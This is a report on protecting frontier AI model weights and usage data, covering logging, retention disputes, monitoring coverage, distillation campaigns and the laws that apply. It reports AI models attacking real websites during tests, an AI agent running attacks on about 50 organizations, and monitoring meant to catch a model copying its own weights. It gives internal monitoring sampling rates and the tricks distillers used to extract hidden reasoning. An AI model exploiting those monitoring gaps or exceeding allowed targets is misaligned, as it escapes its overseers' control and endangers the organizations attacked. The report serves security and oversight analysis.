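It is unclear how much of this Anthropic requires of its hosts. In its May 2025 description of ASL-3, Anthropic listed controls that partners running its models must have, including code review by several people, protection against insiders, penetration tests and approval for access. The list doesn't include egress limits or confidential computing, but it may not be complete. AWS has since said that it uses signed measurements for the software that handles weights on Bedrock, but it hasn't said who holds the key to the stored file. If AWS holds the key, attestation can show Anthropic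 what software is running, but Anthropic can't stop AWS from decrypting the weights somewhere else.

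## What must be logged, and who may read the logs?

When the defences fail, the companies involved need records to find out what happened. A weight log records who read, copied or loaded the weights, on which machine, and with whose approval. A usage log records what each account sent to the running model and what the model returned. The weight log contains almost nothing private, so companies can keep it for years. The usage log holds a lot of confidential customer information, and Anthropic has twice changed its rules about keeping one since the start of June.

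### What a weight log needs

An investigator who suspects a theft must work out which copy the thief took, when, and where it went. Each log entry should therefore record the person or program that opened the weights file, the machine used, the file's version, how much data was read, where it was sent, and who approved the access and why.

Most entries will be routine, because software loads the weights whenever a host restarts a machine or adds a new one. The investigator looks for unusual entries, such as a load onto a machine that serves no customers, or a read that nobody approved. To find them, the investigator compares the log with other records, including approvals, network traffic and repair visits.

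A log of file reads would miss a thief who copies the weights from the memory of a machine that has already loaded them. Only records of activity on the machine or data leaving it could reveal the theft. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April and expanded this kind of recording. The company also cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, which makes unexpected access easier to spot.

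Companies should keep these logs for years. Google found Linwei Ding's first uploads by searching network records that went back about a year and a half, and would have missed them if it had deleted the records after a month. State intrusions often last longer than that. Storing the logs is cheap because a host that wrote 10,000 one-kilobyte entries a day would fill less than four gigabytes a year.

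The host has to create the log for its own machines, but it shouldn't hold the only copy. In Habryka's scenario, the cloud executive who orders the theft could also order an engineer to delete the evidence. The host can prevent this by sending each log entry to the developer immediately. The developer's staff are also possible suspects, so the people who can read the weights should not be able to edit the log.

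A second copy of the log doesn't help if the host never writes the entry, so the best check is a record that the host has no part in making. If the developer keeps the key to the encrypted weights, its key server can record each time it releases the key, and the developer can compare these records with the host's log. The developer should also treat it as an alarm if records suddenly stop, since nobody noticed for eleven months that Anthropic's vendor traffic was producing no recorded flags.

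Companies can also make it hard to change old entries unnoticed. Each new entry includes a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters or removes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. A dishonest administrator could recalculate all of them, but if another company had already saved the latest one, the two copies would differ.

### What a usage log needs

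For each use of the running model, an investigator needs the account and key, the time, the network address, the safeguards in force, the request and the answer. The investigator also needs the name of the person behind the account, which often only the partner knows.

Some usage records survive even if the provider keeps no text. Anthropic charges by the token, so it presumably records how much each account used and when. Its older zero data retention agreements bar it in most cases from keeping a customer's requests and answers, but it still keeps the results from its safety classifiers. If someone stole a partner's key, these records might show a sudden burst of use at three in the morning, but they would not show which unpatched flaws the thief had learned about, which is what the partner would most urgently want to know.

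### Why single requests are not enough

Under the older agreements, automated systems checked each request for misuse when it arrived, and Anthropic then discarded the text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that such checks can miss misuse spread across many requests. For example, someone may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns are also easier to recognize when many requests are examined together.

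A sequence of requests might worry a reviewer even if an administrator could have good reason to make each one. For example, one request might ask for a list of machines on a network that need updating, another for a script that logs in to them, and a third for a list of documents sorted by sensitivity. AI agents split up work in a similar way. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen logins from one session to the next.

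Hijacked accounts are an even harder problem for a model like Mythos. A bank looking for security flaws in its own systems and a thief using the bank's login to find the same flaws may send almost identical requests. The difference is in the timing, location and amount of use, which no one can judge from a single request.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of conversations with Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them. The rule mainly affected organizations that previously had zero retention. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot change. The data is deleted after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Flagged conversations can be kept for up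 to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

A 30-day retention period would have covered the roughly two weeks in April when contractors could use Mythos Preview, but it is too short for an intrusion that goes unnoticed for longer. If a partner discovers that a key was stolen 90 days earlier, the logs of unflagged requests from the first 60 days will already have been deleted.

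### Why customers objected

A Glasswing partner sends the model its source code and gets back descriptions of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. At the pace partners reported between April and July, a month of logs would describe more than 30,000 verified flaws. The logs would be spread across the systems of Anthropic and the cloud companies, and a spy who stole them would learn about the flaws without needing the model.

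Anthropic's limits on its own reviewers do little against an intruder who breaks into the log storage. Encryption with a customer-controlled key helps more, and Anthropic offers it to some organizations.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that companies in regulated industries had another objection, because strict rules often govern who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or unpublished financial information. They accepted that a person should check a flagged conversation, but wanted their own trained staff to do it. If another company stores their data, these companies may also have to notify all their customers and rewrite contracts.

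Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic dropped the requirement after this pushback. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, its own system for monitoring without retention, so Anthropic also risked losing customers to OpenAI.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta in November. It developed the system with more than 100 customers, including the security chiefs of large US banks. EFS works roughly like this:

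1. The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account and chooses the encryption keys and access rules.
2. The customer's requests and the model's answers go into that storage. Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copies after the transfer.
3. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and signs of stolen logins.
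4. If they find a worrying pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no requests or answers.
5. The customer's security team collects the alert, looks up the original conversations and decides what to do.

"Zero data retention" here means that the provider retains nothing and the customer stores the conversations. Anthropic's software can read them, but its employees can't.

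Eligible organizations can use EFS with Mythos 5.2. The payments company FIS, which takes part in Project Glasswing, praised EFS for keeping data in the company's own account and sending alerts to its own security team. Customers who use EFS pay for the storage and can't use Anthropic's batch service or hosted agents, which require Anthropic to store data.

According to Pogorelec, the cloud company runs the monitoring on Amazon Bedrock and on Google's managed version of Claude, and all the data stays there. Microsoft Foundry was not yet supported in late November.

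Anthropic relaxed the old rule before EFS was ready, giving eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 from September until they could move to the new system. During that time, Anthropic presumably could not look for patterns across those customers' requests, although it could still check each one.

### What EFS cannot reconstruct later

EFS answers the customers' objection well, because a thief who breaks into Anthropic would no longer find every partner's conversations in one place. But it makes some later investigations harder.

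Anthropic has repeatedly had to search old conversations for problems it didn't know about at the time, including the gap in its vendors' safeguards and the tests that reached the open internet. If it learned of a new kind of attack next year, it would need an EFS customer's help to search that customer's old conversations, and the customer might have deleted them.

An intruder who controls the partner's cloud account could also delete or steal the log, which a thief with only an API key could not do. The partner can reduce this risk by keeping the log in a separate account, under different administrators, with a setting that blocks deletion for a fixed period.

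A campaign that uses stolen accounts at several partners is harder to catch if each partner holds only part of the evidence. Anthropic originally argued that it needed retention to compare activity across accounts, which also matters for detecting distillation. The published descriptions of EFS do not make clear how far it can compare one customer's traffic with another's. If an attacker used one account on Bedrock and another on Google's managed service, probably no single monitor would cover both.

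The system also depends on the partner to act on alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, because nobody at Anthropic reads it. A bank has good reason to investigate when someone uses a stolen login against it. It has less reason to admit that its own employee used Mythos to attack another company, and a dishonest security manager could close the case. Anthropic could reduce this problem without reading any conversations by requiring an answer to each serious alert within a few days and suspending accounts that don't respond.

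It is also unclear what happens to a flagged conversation. Anthropic's general rules allow it to keep one even when the customer has zero retention. Keeping it would help an investigator, but is hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic keeps no copies under EFS.

### How much of its own traffic Anthropic checks

A company can log everything and still check very little of it. The best published figures come from the August Risk Report, and they cover only traffic inside Anthropic, not partners' use of Mythos. ai.rud.is lists the share of each kind of traffic that automated monitors checked. The last two columns add the calculated chance that a monitor picking requests at random checks at least one from a group of 10 or 100.

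| Internal traffic | Share checked | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with written reasoning, from common agent software | All | 100% | 100% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% | Over 99% |
| Answers with written reasoning in which the model uses tools | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Other requests in which the model uses tools | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
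| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% | 2% |

The monitor read only what the model produced for the two kinds of traffic with written reasoning, and also read the request for the others. A second automated stage removed false alarms and passed about 50 cases a week to researchers, who reviewed them by hand.

Checking a quarter of the high-impact actions is probably enough to notice a model that misbehaves often, but checking one request in 500 is too little to notice rare misbehavior. A monitor may also fail to recognize a bad request that it sees, so the true chance of detection is lower than the table suggests.

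These figures go up to mid-July, and Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. Anthropic also acknowledged that its earlier work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had monitored some risky tests as they happened, but had generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

thezvi used that failure to question a larger claim. Part of Anthropic's case that its models are safe is that monitoring would reveal a model trying to copy its own weights out of the company. But Anthropic had been slow to notice its models' attacks on real websites during tests. The comparison isn't exact, because those tests ran on another company's machines, while the weights are on systems that Anthropic and its hosts watch more closely. It is still a good reason to want someone outside the company to test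 the monitoring.

### Who checks the companies' claims?

According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This is the most direct outside test so far, and it is useful evidence because the tester could work on the system itself. But it covered the monitoring of Anthropic's own models, not the protection of weights on a cloud company's machines.

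Other reviewers have mostly read documents. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on weight security, and the company promised to show some outside reviewers the passages it had removed from the public version and ask them whether the removals were justified. This can stop a company from hiding an embarrassing fact by calling it sensitive, but reading that two people must approve access to the weights doesn't tell a reviewer whether the rule works.

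Close reading can also be valuable. When METR reviewed the February Risk Report, it noted that Anthropic's conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The review did not cover security. In August, Anthropic said it also planned to work with METR on an independent review of the summer's incidents.

An auditor could test a claim about weight access by comparing the weight log with the approvals, key releases and network records for a few randomly chosen days. The auditor could also arrange a harmless unapproved access and see whether anyone noticed. Neither test requires copying the weights or reading customers' conversations, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse them. The auditor would need permission from Anthropic and the cloud companies.

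### What a partner could prove about its own users

If 75 people at a partner share one API key and Anthropic suspects one of them of misusing Mythos, it can identify the partner but not the person. The partner should therefore send all requests through its own gateway, a server that makes each employee log in and records who sent what.

Anthropic's Compliance API gives customers a record of activity, and Anthropic keeps the main activity feed for six years. But for customers who build on the Claude API, the service doesn't include requests or answers. To show what an employee asked for, the partner has to keep its own copy of the text or use a system like EFS.

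The partner could still edit its log before handing it over. To help detect this, the partner could send Anthropic the log's latest fingerprint, of the kind described earlier, each night. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the conversations, but if a dispute arose months later, Anthropic or an auditor could use it to check that the log still matched. The bill would help to reveal missing entries. If Anthropic charged for ten million tokens and the log accounted for only eight million, the partner would need to explain the difference.

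Partners that use models without the normal cyber safeguards also need to monitor them during the work. Since the summer's incidents, Anthropic has asked outside evaluators to run a monitor configured with the allowed targets. If the model goes beyond them, the monitor should alert a person and stop the test. In August the company was preparing similar practices for partners with Mythos 5. The resulting records could help an honest partner show that its model stayed within the agreed targets, but they would not show what an employee later did with an exploit copied from the screen.

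## Can the model be copied through its API?

A partner's usage log contains the model's answers, and someone who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate them, a process called distillation. Distillation requires no access to the weights, so locked servers and two-party approval do not prevent it.

Distillation is also an ordinary and useful technique. Developers use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that some prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorized distillation from adversarial distillation, which the original developer has not permitted.

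### What the copy learns

The original model is the teacher and the new one is the student. A typical campaign works like this:

1. The copier writes a large set of requests, such as programming problems.
2. The copier sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including any visible reasoning and any actions the teacher takes with software tools.
3. A model or a person discards the bad answers.
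4. The copier trains the student to predict the saved text, one token at a time.
5. The student may then practise on new tasks, with the teacher writing the tasks or marking the results.

In the fourth step, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request, yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position t, and p is the probability the student gave that token after reading everything before it. A token that the student considered 50% likely adds 0.69 to L, and one it considered 90% likely adds only 0.11. The student therefore improves by becoming less surprised by what the teacher writes.

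The student learns from the teacher's saved answers, not its weights, and the student's size and earlier training limit how much it can learn. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, including skills the saved answers don't show. Distillation also requires a good starting model, processors and engineers, so it suits a rival AI company better than a criminal group. But if the company publishes the student, criminals can download it.

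A partial copy can still be dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a student model can gain biological or hacking abilities even when the saved answers contain little about either subject. General reasoning helps with almost every task, so it carries over, but the student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards.

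Limits on outgoing data don't help much either. A copier who collects 10,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would have about 400 megabytes of text, which is 1/2,500 the size of a 1,000-gigabyte weight file. At the current price of Mythos 5.2, the answers would cost about $4,000, plus the cost of the requests.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid the copying among unrelated customers' requests.

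The September report covers seven companies, and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak it sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Each request included the same instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train several versions of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

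Most of the campaigns aimed to extract Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. Anthropic's API normally returns a coded reference to this text instead of the text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

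SenseTime, the sixth company, bought saved conversations from data vendors. MiniMax, the seventh, set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' conversations with American models. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this trade in other people's conversations harder to stop than direct copying, because the buyer never contacts the developer.

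These totals measure traffic, not how much the student models improved. For example, most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Anthropic also made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

### Did anyone copy Fable or Mythos?

Anthropic says one distillation case in its September report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The only matching case it describes is Zhipu's attempt to copy the hacking skills of Fable, probably Fable 5, before releasing GLM 5.3. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

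Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles and wanted a leading American model to solve them. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the answers, so Zhipu's employees eventually switched to another American company's top model and to Claude Opus 4.6, which they used mainly to grade the other model's answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

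US agencies describe a more successful attempt to copy Fable. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory (2026) warning American developers about Chinese copying. They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train its Kimi-K3 model. In its account of Moonshot, Anthropic names only Opus, but it says the "vast majority" of one batch of requests went to that model, so some may have gone to others. Moonshot could also have bought Fable conversations from a reseller without Anthropic noticing.

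The difference matters because Fable 5, the public model, has the same weights as Mythos 5, the withheld one. If the agencies are right, a rival has already trained on answers from Fable 5, though probably on few that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked.

The agencies' warning is important evidence because they may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, but some details in the warning are unreliable. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for two models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models it copied from.

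### What the agencies alleged, and the replies

The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. Only Anthropic accused Xiaomi and SenseTime.

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and the Chinese government likely knew. The companies reached the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, and resellers that hide their customers' identities. They spread their requests across several routes so that no single provider would see the whole campaign, and switched routes automatically when one stopped working.

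The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. The published numbers don't support a claim that strong. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much of China's progress in AI comes from copying. A company that sends millions of requests clearly finds the answers useful, but it may also have strong researchers of its own.

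None of the six companies appears to have replied publicly to the warning, but the Chinese government has responded to the wider accusation. In April, the Chinese embassy called a White House memo's allegation of industrial-scale copying "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, according to Martindale, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Neither response addresses the evidence about particular accounts.

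### Why vetted access helps, and how a stolen account weakens it

Anthropic is safest when it has few users and knows who they are. A reseller can open thousands of Fable accounts with false names and stolen cards, but each applicant for Mythos has to pass an identity check and explain their work. Anthropic can also compare a partner's requests with the work the partner described, so a bank that suddenly asks for solutions to thousands of unrelated programming puzzles should stand out.

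A compromised partner account gives a thief an identity that Anthropic has already approved, along with ordinary traffic to hide in. Suppose a partner has 75 users who each hold 100 conversations with Mythos a day. A thief who wanted 10,000 conversations in a month would add about 330 a day to the partner's 7,500, an increase of less than 5%. At a partner with five equally busy users, the same theft would raise traffic by two-thirds. The theft is therefore harder to notice at a large partner, which also has more logins to steal.

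Resellers already use stolen API keys, and Anthropic reports that the keys they use often belong to legitimate companies. In one case, criminals stole companies' AI keys from their software vendors and used one for about three weeks. A partner's Mythos key could reach resellers in the same way, even if the original thief did not know which model it gave access to.

The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April had enough time to collect a useful amount of its output. Collecting 10,000 conversations in two weeks would require about 30 an hour, which a simple program could manage. This is why thezvi worried more about distillation than about weapons. Anthropic later said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview, which is reassuring, particularly since it reviewed the contractors' logs. But Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" to mean industrial-scale campaigns,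 so the statement might not cover a few people who saved their conversations.

Someone trying to copy the model may not need to send it any requests. If a partner stores its conversations with the model in its own cloud account, a thief who breaks into that account can take months of them without adding any traffic for Anthropic to notice.

### Making the answers harder to learn from

Anthropic's August Risk Report explains the company's defences and defines a distillation attack as getting around controls, such as regional restrictions, to systematically collect a model's outputs without authorization and train another model on them. A partner that trained a model on answers from its own approved account might fall outside this definition, even though it had broken its agreement.

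According to ai.rud.is, an attack succeeds if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology in which the model works as an agent. Transcripts are saved conversations that may each contain many exchanges. The improvement requirement is sensible because a large collection of useless transcripts does little harm. The transcript threshold is low compared with the campaigns Anthropic has seen, since Alibaba alone made 15,000 times as many exchanges.

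The company described two main defences:

- **Summarized reasoning.** The user sees a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. Anthropic has done this by default since Claude Opus 4.
- **Paraphrased connector text.** An agent often writes a few lines between actions about what it found and what it will do next. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites these passages as shorter paraphrases if they are between 50 and 500 tokens long.

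Both remove detail that a student model could learn from. A student trained only on a finished repair to a program has to work out how to find the fault. If its training data also includes the teacher model's reasoning, it can learn which clues led to the repair and which ideas the teacher rejected.

Anthropic tested the defences by training base models on transcripts from real use. Base models have had their general training but have not yet learned to act as assistants. The defences clearly reduced how much these models improved on coding and hacking tests, but the results for biology were mixed. This may be because a biology answer often contains the useful facts in its final text, which the defences don't change, whereas coding and hacking depend more on a long series of decisions.

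Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who deliberately try to get around them. The test used ordinary transcripts, so it could not measure how well the defences would work against a copier like Moonshot that tricks the model into revealing its reasoning. A bug also weakened the paraphrasing on one service for a few days after Fable 5's launch.

As of mid-July, the defences applied only to Fable 5. Anthropic had summarized reasoning on earlier models too, so presumably only the paraphrasing was limited to Fable 5. If so, Mythos 5 partners were receiving the original text between actions, and someone trying to copy the model would have gotten better material from a stolen partner account than from a Fable account.

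Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts, starting with Fable 5.1, from changing the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence that newer methods had cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to tokens of reasoning. The figure can include only the copying that Anthropic detects. Even a 99% cut to a campaign of Alibaba's size would leave the equivalent of 1.5 million exchanges.

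OpenAI has taken a similar approach. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, which supports hiding the original. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Even at a 0.2% success rate, a copier who tried 12,000 different tricks would find about 24 that worked and could reuse them until OpenAI blocked them.

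These defences have a drawback for honest users. O'Shei argues that people need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, ideally before it does something destructive. This objection is serious for partners who let Mythos attack their own systems. A developer could show vetted partners the full reasoning, but that would make each partner's logs a better target for anyone trying to copy the model.

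The agencies also recommended slightly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers so that the student models learn less from them. This is riskier for Mythos than for a general chatbot. If Anthropic wrongly suspected a power company, it could send that company a subtly faulty repair for a critical system.

### Is it still worth withholding the weights?

Withholding the weights still prevents the worse loss, which is theft of the model itself. Unlike someone who steals the weights, someone copying the model through its API has to collect answers for days or weeks and pay to train another model on them, and that model may lack the skill they wanted. Anthropic also has a chance to stop the collection partway.

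Withholding Mythos gives weaker protection against a patient rival, especially now that anyone can buy answers from the same weights through Fable. Fable's classifiers make it hard to collect working exploits, which would be the most direct training data for hacking. But they don't block most ordinary programming, and Anthropic's research suggests that general skill learned from such work carries over to hacking. Fable's safeguards therefore slow the copying of Mythos's hacking ability but probably don't prevent it.

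Other companies' models matter too, because Zhipu gave up on Fable and turned to one that was easier to copy. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled hacking skills from leading American models while developing GLM 5.3, which ai.rud.is ranks level with Mythos 5. That ranking is one blogger's judgement, and nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of the model's skill came from copying. But if the ranking is roughly right, a rival came close to Mythos within months without its weights or a partner's login. Anthropic can delay rivals by protecting its own models' answers, but the delay will be short if another developer sells similar answers with weaker safeguards.

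## What do law and contract require of developers and partners?

The laws that mention model weights apply to the companies that train models. They don't directly bind a cloud company that hosts somebody else's model, or a partner that only sends requests. Those companies' duties come mainly from contracts, and the most important contracts are secret. Among the rules written for AI, only a voluntary European code for developers sets a fixed deadline for reporting stolen weights even if the theft hasn't hurt anyone.

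### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, and it places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law, as reproduced in AGORA, a public database of AI rules (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from being changed or transferred without permission by anyone inside or outside the company.

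SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A company could describe weak protection in its framework and still comply, but it would have to provide at least what it described. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic committed 100 times that amount in usage credits to Glasswing. When Habryka accused Anthropic of breaking its security policy in November 2025, he could only argue with the company's staff. A similar dispute about the wording of an SB 53 framework could now go to court.

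SB 53 does not define "unreleased". The word could mean weights that the developer has not let anyone download, which would cover Mythos and Fable, or the weights of a model not yet on sale, which would exclude both. The first reading fits better because the word describes the weights rather than the model, and Anthropic sells access to Fable without releasing its weights.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied Mythos without anyone being hurt, Anthropic would therefore have no duty to tell the state. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that late changes to the bill narrowed some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, so the gap was probably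 deliberate.

The developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft does not count as a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt, so one that only endangers people does not trigger this deadline.

Members of the public can also report incidents, so a cloud engineer or a partner's employee could do so. The law protects a developer's own employees from retaliation if their job is to manage these risks. According to the committee analysis, lawmakers dropped contractors from that protection.

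Google trains models large enough to count as frontier models under the law, and Amazon and Microsoft may too. The law binds these companies as developers only for their own frontier models. A copy of Claude on Google's machines is still Anthropic's model, so Anthropic is presumably still responsible for reporting its theft.

SB 53 lets developers black out passages in the documents it requires them to publish, for example to protect their security, but they must explain what they removed and keep the full text for five years. If this rule covers the caveats that Anthropic blacked out of its August Risk Report, Anthropic must preserve them. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a secrecy clause might override the duty to report what happened to a copy of Mythos on a classified network.

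### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the security of unreleased weights among the subjects a developer's framework must cover. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, stolen weights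 count as such an incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so the shorter deadline does not apply to a theft that causes neither.

In New York, large developers must register with a new state office by 1 January, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A summary on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

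Private citizens and companies cannot sue under the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A hospital attacked by someone using stolen weights would need another legal ground to sue, such as negligence.

### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover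 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Mythos's physical infrastructure includes datacentres owned by Amazon and Google. Article 55 still makes Anthropic, as the provider, responsible for protecting that infrastructure, so the Commission could fine Anthropic for weak protection in a building it doesn't own. This gives Anthropic a legal reason to demand inspection rights from its hosts.

The Act does not define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed. Each signatory must specify the types of attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state. The Code does not specify how well-placed an insider the company must plan for, which was the main issue in the dispute over ASL-3.

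The Code's list of protections includes:

- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- background checks on employees and contractors who could read them
- independent reviews of the company's security

A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. It may also skip the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. Anthropic would still have to protect Mythos 5 if Zhipu's GLM 5.3 were equally capable, because the exemption covers only less capable models.

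The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that a model's involvement led to. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code lists the exfiltration of weights as an example. The five-day rule also refers to breaches that the model's involvement led to. That wording fits an escape by the model better than a theft by an engineer who copies a file, so a company could argue that the rule doesn't cover ordinary theft. But because the Code names exfiltration of weights, a cautious signatory would report the theft.

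| Rule | When the developer must report stolen weights | Does it bind a cloud host? | Does it bind a partner that only sends requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Within 15 days, if the theft results in death or bodily injury | Only for models it trains itself | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Only for models it trains itself | No |
| Article 55 | Without undue delay, if the theft leads to serious harm | Only for models it provides itself | No |
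| EU Code of Practice | Within five days | Only if it has signed, and for its own models | No |

Europe's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, fills part of the gap. It requires a cloud company to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A copied weight file could well qualify, because the definition includes incidents that can cause considerable damage to other companies. The directive also covers many banks, power companies and other organizations like those that joined Glasswing, but a stolen login to an AI model would often be too minor for them to report.

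### Export controls on weights and on use

The United States briefly planned to restrict exports of model weights. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, unless anyone could already download them. The exceptions were mainly for companies based in the United States and close allies. Amazon could probably have run Claude in its own Melbourne datacentre without a licence, but a developer would have needed one to give a copy to a company outside that group.

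On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. No general licence requirement for weights appears to have replaced it.

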